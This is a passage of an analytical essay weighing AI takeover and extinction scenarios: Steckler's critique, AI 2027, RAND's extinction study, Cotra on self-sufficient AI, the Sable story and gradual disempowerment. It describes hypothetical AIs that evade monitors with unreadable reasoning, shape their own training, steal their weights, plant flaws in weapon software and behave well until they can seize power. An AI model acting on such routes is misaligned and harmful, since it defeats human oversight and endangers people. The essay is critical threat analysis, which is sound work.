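Hard power is control by force, through weapons, soldiers, police and the industry that supplies them. In her account of the Hugging Face attack, Cotra describes a path to hard power that resembles the race ending. Companies hand more and more work to AI agents, until a rogue group of agents runs an AI company and develops its future systems. By then, governments and militaries may depend fully on those systems, "making it possible to seize hard power".

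Jake Steckler, who has commanded a military company with attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones, quotes that passage in order to dispute it. He takes the recent incidents seriously, including the attack on Hugging Face, but doubts that they are the first steps towards a military overthrow. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, sets out three routes that a rogue AI could combine:

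- It could take control of weapons that already exist. In the most common version of the story, these are drones and other systems that the military has built and handed over to AI.
- It could build its own arsenal, in automated factories or by persuading people to do the manufacturing.
- It could get armed forces not to fight, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal.

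Most of Steckler's evidence concerns the first route. The United States has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and millions of small arms. People operate and guard this equipment, and most of it is not connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, and says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of that even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The drones now in service mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, not general-purpose models. Crews still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

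He also doubts that the military could replace all this quickly, even if it wanted to. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the generals overcome their discomfort and bring Agent-5 into the armed forces and the arms industry within a few months.

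Steckler concludes that no single obstacle is insurmountable but that the unlikely steps compound. This is right for the steps along one route, but the routes are alternatives, so each additional route raises the overall chance of success. If three independent routes each had a 5 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 14 percent of the time. The steps along a route also aren't independent, because a government frightened enough of its rival to automate its drones is more likely to automate its factories.

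The best reply to him is that a rogue AI wouldn't need to capture existing weapons if people built new ones that it could control. Steckler cites a recent post on the forum LessWrong that makes this argument, "Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over". Militaries have their own reasons to want weapons that act without a human operator, because such weapons react faster, spare soldiers, and keep working when an enemy jams the signal. Once an army consists largely of these weapons, without the guards and pilots who protect today's equipment, whoever controls the software controls the army. An AI system that wrote or maintains that software is well placed to control it.

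Events in 2026 give this some support. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reports that the Senate is considering a bill to encourage autonomous military systems, with some guardrails, and that the Pentagon is revising its policy on AI weapons that can kill. At the United Nations, American officials warned against global standards that might hamper innovation. Sankaet Pathak, whose company Foundation makes humanlike robots with weapons, says there is no use refusing to arm robots when China and Russia will arm theirs. People have made this argument without an AI's help, and it is much the same as the one Agent-5 makes to the generals.

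The machines in the same article are still a long way from an army without soldiers. Foundation's robot gingerly loads a mortar in a promotional film, and the next step The Spokesman-Review describes is a drone that picks its own targets after a person activates it. A weapon that chooses targets with narrow AI also isn't controlled by a chatbot company's model. An AI would need a way to take control of it, such as a flaw the AI had planted while writing the weapon's code.

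Steckler's third route may be the more serious threat to his argument. Hackers couldn't have interfered with his helicopters, but he would presumably have kept them on the ground if his superiors had ordered it. In the race ending, the AI mainly influences the people who give such orders. By late 2029 most humans wouldn't resist even if they could, because the AI has captured their political institutions. This route requires leaders who have come to rely on one adviser, but no change in how the military fights. It is also less secure than owning the weapons, since leaders lose elections, change their minds and listen to rivals.

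Both sides agree that a transfer of hard power would take some time. Steckler expects the world to become more alert to the risks of AI during the years it takes to transform an army. But in *AI 2027*, the AI behaves perfectly while it waits, so people trust it more each week and make jokes about those who warned of disaster.

So far events favour Steckler, in that AI agents have misbehaved early and conspicuously, and people have noticed. But those agents made little effort to hide from people, and the race ending depends on one that does. Noticing may also not be enough. In the race ending, OpenBrain catches Agent-4, newspapers print the story and Congress issues subpoenas, but the committee still votes to continue. Steckler's optimism therefore also requires that the people who notice can stop the handover while a rival is close behind.

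### How the dates have held up

AI 2027 makes a less firm prediction than its title suggests. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for the decisive advances in AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than the best human engineers was already 2030. They trusted their account up to the end of 2026 more than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. They thought the advances of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster than described.

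They have since moved their dates back more than once. An update in July 2025 put the median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. At the end of December 2025 their research group, AI Futures, published a new model that put fully autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, compared with March and December 2027 in the story (summarised in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*). Kokotajlo wrote at the time that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*, and gave his own forecast as around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The group keeps revising these figures, so each is provisional.

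The December model did not include a date for a takeover. In the story, people die two and a half years after superintelligence arrives, so the same gap would now put their deaths in 2036 or 2037.

The accuracy of the early chapters is weak evidence about the later ones. All the predictions that could be checked by late 2026 concern software, computing power, money and politics, while the robots, economic zones and new weapons come in 2028 or later. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, has the same limitation. It correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and export controls on AI chips more than a year before ChatGPT, but neither success is evidence that he can predict how fast factories can build more factories.

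### Who read it, and what they might conclude

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their goal was predictive accuracy. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. They compare the project to the war games in which the American military plays through a conflict over Taiwan. Having to choose each move in such a game shows the players questions they had missed, even though nobody expects the game to match the real war. Putting dates in a scenario also lets others check later whose predictions were wrong.

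Yoshua Bengio recommended AI 2027, while noting that nobody can know the future. Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, the transcript of a video about the scenario, quotes a politician in Washington who says he is worried and has read the paper. Kaveh calls AI 2027 a foundational text on existential risk from AI and a major source for many people who have recently predicted extinction. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus compared it to a Netflix thriller and, as The Independent reports, called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez rejects the timeline but thinks the scenario starts useful discussions.

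Steckler worries about stories like this one because he expects policymakers and national security professionals, the most important audience, to dismiss the idea of a dramatic takeover. He would rather talk to them about badly controlled AI in today's military, since many of the same precautions would help against both.

The opposite worry is that officials will believe the story and draw the wrong conclusion. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction to help make it come true, but they deny doing this and say they hope none of it happens. The plot is clear enough as a warning. Every time someone proposes slowing down, someone else objects that DeepCent is close behind, and the people who win the argument this way eventually die.

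But a reader could also conclude from AI 2027 that a lead of a few months decides who rules the world. Even the hopeful ending could leave this impression, since the United States slows down just long enough to make its AI safe, merges its leading projects, and then bargains with China's weaker system from a position of strength. Officials who find this convincing have a reason to want a bigger lead first or, if their country is behind, to act before it's too late. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander imagines China realising that America will reach superintelligence three months earlier and wondering whether to bomb American data centres. He hopes the same realisation might instead produce a deal.

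The AI companies were already competing when *AI 2027* appeared, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years. Showing that the scenario made anyone race would therefore require evidence of its effect on readers, such as a budget request or memo that cites it as a reason to go faster. A politician who says he has read it and is worried might go on to support either racing or slowing down.

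## RAND's extinction study: killing everyone and surviving without them

The race ending of *AI 2027* finishes with a biological attack. A month after that scenario appeared, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether such an attack could reach everyone on Earth.

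In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) describes the study he did with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The collapse of society or the death of billions didn't count as extinction. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis, which was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out.

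### Bombs, germs and gases

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 of the world's 8 billion alive. Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and this disease would leave more than a hundred times that number. He and his colleagues thought an attack could in principle come closer to killing everyone. But some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI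 could wipe out humanity*, a press report that quotes the study at length, the team could not determine whether such an attack was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat", though they weren't sure what AI would contribute. Secrecy seems to be the hardest part, because the AI would have to hide an industry of roughly that size, or a smaller one that ran for years, from international monitoring.

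So the hypothesis did not clearly hold. The team found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons, left the question of pathogens open, and described the gases as a potential falsification. Anyone who cites the study as proof that AI can't kill us all has misread it. The team also acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

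In all three cases, the RAND team concluded that extinction would be implausible unless someone deliberately sought it. That seems right for these methods, but not for every way of dying out. People have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, mostly by taking over their habitats. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would do the same to us, and the team did not examine a case of that kind.

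### What an exterminating AI would need

Vermeer lists four things that the AI would need, and says that its project would fail if it lacked any of them:

- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

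This list resembles the four requirements for a coherent takeover story, but its first item is much narrower. An AI with almost any large ambition would benefit from power, but very few ambitions would require it to kill everyone.

The last item is upkeep, which even an AI with no interest in its own future would need. Scattered people would survive the collapse of society, and the AI would have to keep running until it had killed them. But after the collapse, the power stations and data centres would have no staff. The RAND team expected that in a pandemic, once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

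### Who keeps the power on

A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that data centres and power grids depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews, cooling technicians, construction labourers and repair workers. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) asks what AI systems would have to do for themselves if every human suddenly died.

Without humans, AI systems would need to operate robots that maintain, repair and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient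 if it could keep copying itself indefinitely in this way.

Machines and manuals might not be enough to keep industry running without people. In a debate with Cotra in Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the equipment and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because the workers know thousands of things about particular machines that are hard to write down. Other work requires somebody to be present in scattered places, such as a mine in Chile, a telephone pole or the crawl space under a building, and a robot that can do 99 percent of a job still needs a person nearby for the rest.

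Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this kind of knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable. She also expects future systems to be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error might work for a chip plant, which can stand idle while the systems learn to run it, but it's riskier for a power grid because the systems need electricity while they learn.

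Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median forecast is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving in the next twenty years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never arriving. Lee doesn't dispute Cotra's guess that AI currently needs the work of tens of millions of people.

An AI that depends on those people has a strong reason not to kill them. If its computers would stop within weeks without them, the world it would rule (*A* in Carlsmith's condition) is worth almost nothing to a system with long-term goals. Cotra notes that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

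But the AI could attack before it was self-sufficient if it was confident of becoming so before its supplies ran out. Existing chips could keep working for years without a chip plant. Stored fuel would last longer once most demand for electricity had gone, provided something kept the grid stable. Its decision whether to attack would therefore depend on what would fail first and whether it had enough robots to fix it.

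Dependence also protects only the people the AI depends on. If it needs 50 million workers, it needs about 0.6 percent of humanity. The number would be higher if other people had to feed and look after the workers, but it could still leave out most people alive today. The AI would also have no reason to leave the workers in charge, since it might rule them while they kept the power on. Cotra therefore wants to know how fast the number of people AI needs is falling. Once an AI population needs only a few thousand people, a small group of volunteers or captives would be enough.

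### The weapon nobody has thought of

The main criticism of the RAND study is that it covers only means people already know about. The team chose three threats commonly seen as dangers to humanity's survival. A system far cleverer than people might find a fourth that no one has planned for, just as no general in 1900 was planning for nuclear weapons.

Vermeer and his colleagues could fairly answer that nobody can calculate the death toll of an unknown weapon. But that means the failure of three scenarios doesn't rule out extinction by AI, even though one workable scenario would have shown it was possible. Vermeer's conclusion that killing everyone would be very hard is reasonable for the methods he examined, but his study provides little evidence about others.

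The study also considers a campaign against people who are still free to respond. An AI that had already taken control could forbid the isolation that saves people in a pandemic or shut down atmospheric monitoring, and it would have no deadline. The difficulty of killing everyone in one campaign is therefore a poor guide to how safe people would be after a takeover.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, rest much of their case on unknown means. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. Scott Alexander, reviewing it for Astral Codex Ten, credits them with "new heights of unambivalence".

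### Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as recounted in SuperSummary's study guide, is a story about an AI called Sable. A company called Galvanic leaves Sable working on mathematics overnight on 200,000 chips. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and during the night its reasoning changes into a form that Galvanic's monitors can't follow. It also repeats certain thoughts while it solves problems, so that the next round of training will build them into every later copy. Galvanic notices nothing and releases Sable to its customers.

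The copies work together to steal Sable's weights, pay for computing power through theft or fraud, earn money as remote freelancers and sabotage rival AI companies. Sable still needs human workers, so it looks for a disease that will let it choose whom to save. In the pandemic that follows, people depend on a version of Sable to design their treatments. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and robots gradually replace the dead.

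Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable figures out how its own mind works, redesigns itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. Within about a week it has developed artificial ribosomes, improved versions of the structures that build proteins in living cells. It uses them to make molecular factories that can build copies of themselves from elements in the air, possibly doubling as often as once an hour. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining people deliberately, though people might also die as a side effect when it uses the oceans to cool its fusion reactors.

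Like the AI systems in AI 2027, Sable keeps its workers alive until it can replace them. Until then it uses methods people already understand, such as hacking, fraud, bribery and disease, and a critic can check each one separately. The speed at which robots replace workers is open to the same doubts as in AI 2027.

The molecular factories, by contrast, would solve the problem of upkeep almost at once, because a machine that makes its own parts out of air doesn't need a quartz mine. At one doubling an hour, a gram of them would become a million tonnes in 40 hours if nothing ran short. Bacteria show that microscopic things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone, however intelligent, could quickly develop a far stronger artificial version. The story also departs furthest from the RAND study here, because extinction no longer has to be anyone's objective.

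Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend the details of the Sable story as a forecast. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, explains that each choice in such a story may look plausible, but a few of them together make any particular path very unlikely. The two think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. Another page, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, describes the plot as especially slow and comprehensible compared with other plausible scenarios. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the makers of a video version changed several of Sable's abilities to match current AI more closely. These changes don't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, which is only about the ending.

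### Losing to Stockfish

Their confidence in that ending rests partly on a comparison with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they couldn't predict Stockfish's moves without playing as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They think that as an AI steering events in the real world gets smarter, its actions likewise become harder to predict, while we can be surer that it will achieve its goals.

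This is a good answer to people who won't believe an AI could kill us unless they're told exactly how. People reasonably expect to lose to opponents whose moves they can't foresee. But Kaveh's complaint that writers on AI safety treat the world as a chessboard has some merit here, because chess guarantees things that the world doesn't.

One of them is a long record of games between players of known strength. Chess ratings turn that record into odds. If your opponent's rating is *d* points above yours, your expected score is

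1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, puts his chance of beating the champion Magnus Carlsen at 1 in 24,000, which implies a rating of about 1,100. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3,549. The formula then gives an expected score of less than one in a million, although titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a similar bet on another program, AlphaZero. Its author would stake his life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one.

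We know Stockfish will win because it has won so many games of chess. There is no such record for a superintelligence against humanity, so confidence that the AI would win needs some other basis.

Chess also gives both players the same pieces. titotal tested how much this matters by playing a much stronger engine that started with fewer of them. An engine with only a king can't win at all, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Somewhere between a full set and a bare king, skill stops making up for missing pieces. Handicap games may understate how many missing pieces a cleverer opponent could overcome, since an ordinary engine trains for games that start with a full set. But there is still a limit, and a newly built AI starts with very few resources. It has no factories, hands or power station, and its opponents own the building. The Sable story is largely about how the AI gets more resources.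 Unlike chess players, people in the story often hand them over.

Unlike chess moves, physical actions often don't do exactly what was intended, and small errors can grow. AI Impacts illustrates this with an idealised pinball that bounces between three round discs without friction. If the gap between the discs is twice their radius, a ball that lands slightly off target leaves the curved surface at the wrong angle, and its error is about five times as large when it reaches the next disc. After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to more than two centimetres. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the missing information is the ball's exact starting position. An AI could watch the ball and correct its course with the flippers, but then it would need sensors and moving parts wherever it wanted to act, so it couldn't plan everything from inside a data centre.

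Some of the differences favour the AI. A superintelligence might bribe its opponents, hide that a conflict has begun or persuade bystanders to restrain them, none of which Stockfish can do in a chess game. People can break the rules too, for instance by switching the machine off, but only if they realise in time that they are in a conflict.

Chess shows that we can expect to lose without knowing how, but not that greater intelligence would bring the same advantage where information, materials and time are short. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chess program Stockfish with an AI that is better than people at steering the real world. If "better at steering" means the AI usually gets its way against human opposition, they have assumed that it would win. If it means better at solving problems on a computer, they still need to show that this ability would be enough to win.

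### Can anyone check a story with unnamed means?

80,000 Hours' video reading list *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The book invites that charge because Yudkowsky and Soares can propose another route whenever a critic blocks one. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they suppose that the world has secured the internet and its DNA laboratories. They answer that a superintelligence would find another channel, perhaps by founding a religion or by buying robots to build a secret laboratory.

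They argue that any channel through which a superintelligence can do good also lets it do harm. That is true, but the harm may fall far short of extinction. Someone who can only send letters might ruin a marriage or start a riot, but he couldn't destroy a continent. They need to show that a superintelligence would have a channel through which it could cause extinction, and the existence of a more limited channel doesn't establish that.

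There is historical precedent for unforeseen weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb. If a sceptic had demanded a list of known weapons before then, the bomb would not have been on it. But building it took a great deal of industry as well as cleverness. More than 100,000 people worked on it, in factories that covered whole valleys. The project also shows, though, that a government can keep industry on that scale secret for years.

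This claim may be true even if nobody can test it. The only direct test is to build a superintelligence and see whether anybody survives, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent. The alternative is to test the parts of the claim. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step from an initial failure to extinction needs its own evidence, and that support for one step doesn't carry over to the others. They add that blocking a step makes one route less likely but doesn't settle the overall risk while other routes remain open. By this standard, both sides have gaps, since RAND's team looked at only three routes and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify the decisive steps.

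The dispute matters for policy. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. He opposes shutting AI down because people care a great deal about its benefits. His list makes sense if we already know most of the ways an AI could cause extinction. If a superintelligence could always find another way, guarding against the known ones would only delay it, and the remaining option would be not to build it.

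A takeover story can also specify the AI's methods. The blog Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AI systems are only about as capable as people but eventually outnumber them and control more resources. This scenario doesn't rely on superhuman cunning, and outsiders could check it by finding out how many copies the world's chips can run and what property and machines those copies control.

A story that doesn't specify how an AI kills everyone still has to explain how the AI survives afterward. The AI would have to generate its own electricity and do its own repairs, and investigators can study that without guessing what the weapon was. In Asterisk, Cotra proposes mapping every stage of AI production and tracking how many people each one needs over time. If the total stays in the tens of millions, a story in which an AI with long-term goals kills everyone next year is hard to make coherent,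 however ingenious the method. The exception is an AI that develops something like Sable's molecular factories instead of robots. Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently call that very unlikely, and counting electricians and miners would give little warning of it.

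## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a revolt

An AI that depends on millions of workers has a reason to keep them alive. Governments and companies also depend on people, which may be a large part of why they treat people as well as they do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this dependence by replacing people one job at a time, until they could no longer control the economy, the culture or the state. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

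### Why institutions respond to people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because institutions can't run without their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook how much this second kind of influence matters because we have never seen a society without it.

In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People can buy coffee because others earn a living growing, shipping and brewing it, and they can pay for it because they do useful work themselves. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to work that machines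 couldn't do. AI that matched people at nearly all mental work would leave them little to move to. Wages wouldn't give much warning of this. In a simplified model that the paper bases on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea might keep spreading without human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and unrelated models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little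 harm, and it was mostly people who spread it.

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and carry its weapons. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that abuses its people too badly risks a coup or an uprising. Automated police and weapons would remove much of that risk. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, told the L.A. Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including "who to kill in a war".

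### A state that no longer lives off its workers

Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year in taxes, mostly from workers. After automation, it raises 200 billion, nearly all of it from companies that employ hardly anyone.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from workers | 80 | 10 |
| Revenue from automated companies | 20 | 190 |
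| Loss if unrest cuts workers' taxes by a quarter | 20 | 2.5 |
| Gain if better schools raise workers' taxes by 2 percent | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Before automation, unrest costs the government a fifth of its income, so ministers have to listen, but afterwards it costs little more than 1 percent. If the better schools cost 1 billion a year, they used to pay for themselves but now lose 0.8 billion. The government can afford them more easily than ever, but it no longer needs them. If the automated companies threaten to move a quarter of their business abroad, they put 47.5 billion at risk.

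The government could tax the companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed but create a political problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for money, instead of the state depending on them.

The closest real cases are rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries and serve in its army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed their work.

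One institution might correct another, as when a parliament regulates an industry, but the industry can also influence the parliament. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public opinion, and companies that grow rich by replacing workers could do the same. In the milder outcome the paper describes, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

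### Christiano's whimper and bang

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its first part, civilisation goes out "with a whimper" because machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. For example, police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, but an AI told to reduce reported crime might discourage complaints or hide police failures. People notice such problems and improve the measure, until this work becomes so complicated that they hand it to machines too. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

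In the second part, which ends "with a bang", some systems do seek influence, and they behave well because being useful helps them gain it. Then a war or a cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from a widespread failure, and the systems stop cooperating. People might also lose control quietly, when generals give an order and find that the systems no longer obey.

The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies, as a Vox article about the essay had done. Christiano agreed that readers had misunderstood, and said he expected a robot takeover perhaps a year or so after the whimper. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to act. Shulman doubted that the whimper would last long. He argued that people would use AI systems to repair the damage if the systems were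 still fairly trustworthy, and that if people could no longer repair it, they would soon lose nearly everything.

Christiano thinks the quiet decline probably leads to the familiar kind of takeover. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that the decline could disempower humanity by itself.

### Which requirements drop out

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to have an aim that power would serve, which is one of the four requirements for a coherent takeover story. Carlsmith's condition for a rational attempt doesn't apply, because nobody attempts a takeover. The systems must plan well enough to run a warehouse or draft a law, but they don't have to plan a takeover. They don't need weapons of their own either, but something must still stop people from reversing course, and in this story competition does. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that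 doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals fears a rival whose AI generals decide faster.

The full story needs machines to do almost all the work *before* people lose control, whereas in *AI 2027* the AI systems need that only before they kill everyone. People maintain the machines willingly in the gradual story, as they do in Butler's letter of 1863, but if the machines still need electricians and miners, those workers can strike, and institutions have to take account of them. Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could sustain itself, and if Lee's median of fifty years is right, some workers will keep their bargaining power for a long time.

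Gradual disempowerment has no villain, which makes it easier to believe but harder to tell as a story. In October 2026 CBS News still presented it to readers as "the AI doom scenario you've never heard of".

### Votes, shares and the power to stop

In a modern democracy the right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Most pensioners have stopped working, but politicians are still eager to win their votes. So people might keep their political power even if they lose their economic importance.

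Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while deciding less. Politicians might ask AI systems what to propose, how to word it and what existing law means. A government that didn't need its citizens would also lose less by restricting their rights. The example of pensioners doesn't settle this, because they vote in states run by human judges, clerks and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to help cancel an election. Nobody knows whether votes alone would restrain a government whose staff couldn't refuse orders.

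Owning shares in automated companies might also protect people, though only those who have shares. They could live on the dividends, and the paper accepts that they might stay rich this way. But it cites an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, because the aristocrats owned land when factories were becoming more important, whereas these shareholders would own the automated companies themselves. Christiano's worry applies to them more directly, since he imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world when it isn't.

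It also matters whether people could still stop. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano says "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers wouldn't want a reversal and could prevent one. This is a strong argument that people couldn't stop, but it again depends on AIs that want something. Without that assumption, the case rests on competition and dependence, which people could weaken with treaties and spare human capacity if they acted early enough.

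Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario leaves out too much of society. He objects that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes matters worse, so people move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People have historically interpreted new technologies, organised around them and fought over them. He expects the same with AI, possibly including major conflict before the most advanced systems arrive.

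Opposition of this kind already exists. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, in Common Dreams, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress in November 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. That supports Jedlička's prediction that people will notice and object, but it doesn't show that they will win. Kulveit and colleagues also say that intervention is still possible, so they don't treat disempowerment as certain. They claim that resistance gets harder as people become less necessary, which makes the timing of the opposition as important as its strength.

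### If the owners rule

The power that most people lose might go to a few others. In an interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, says that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences could control the country. Even if AI companies kept control of their systems, he says, a tiny group would hold more concentrated power than anyone in history (Burg and Jekielek, 2026, *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*).

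Rule by the owners of AI would still be human rule, even if it were bad, and it fits the view that AI companies hold the real power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners could keep it. AI systems would do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise closely, and an owner who insisted on checking every decision would fall behind one who didn't. Rule by owners might then be only a stage before nobody is in control. This argument works for owners who compete with each other, but a single owner with no rivals could slow down and check. The less competition there is, the more likely the outcome is to be an ordinary dictatorship with unusually good technology.

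### Kind masters

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow says he thinks being ruled by a machine would be slavery even if it ruled us well. He starts from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers respond by asking how to make the computers kind, and some people would accept a machine that ruled them well. Sparrow objects that people kept by a kind machine would still be its pets.

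He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition in which freedom means having no master. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices.

Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to consider the other's interests as the other sees them. Domination is defined as the capacity for such interference, so a master who never interferes still dominates. A law can restrict people without dominating them if they can effectively challenge it.

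Sparrow argues that people must be able to stop a friendly superintelligence when it fails to persuade them, even if it asks what they want and then carries it out, like a civil service. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but by assumption a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. He thinks it would have to be incapable of wanting to harm people, because even if it were guaranteed never to want to, it could still harm them if it did. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into it, and warns that a machine with fixed motives might be stuck with a mistaken idea of our interests. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

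It may be too strict to test for freedom by asking what a powerful party could do if it wanted to. The army of any democracy could seize power if all its soldiers wanted to, but we don't usually call the citizens slaves. A coup needs thousands of soldiers to agree, and others may resist. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against a single superintelligence, or many copies that act as one. It would be weaker if several systems under separate control could block one another.

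Domination also doesn't fit gradual disempowerment very well. Pettit's definition requires somebody who can choose whether to interfere, and a housing market doesn't choose to price people out of their homes. In the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be powerless without having a master. Bales's concept of disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over the course of civilisation, describes that better.

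### Authority the machines haven't earned

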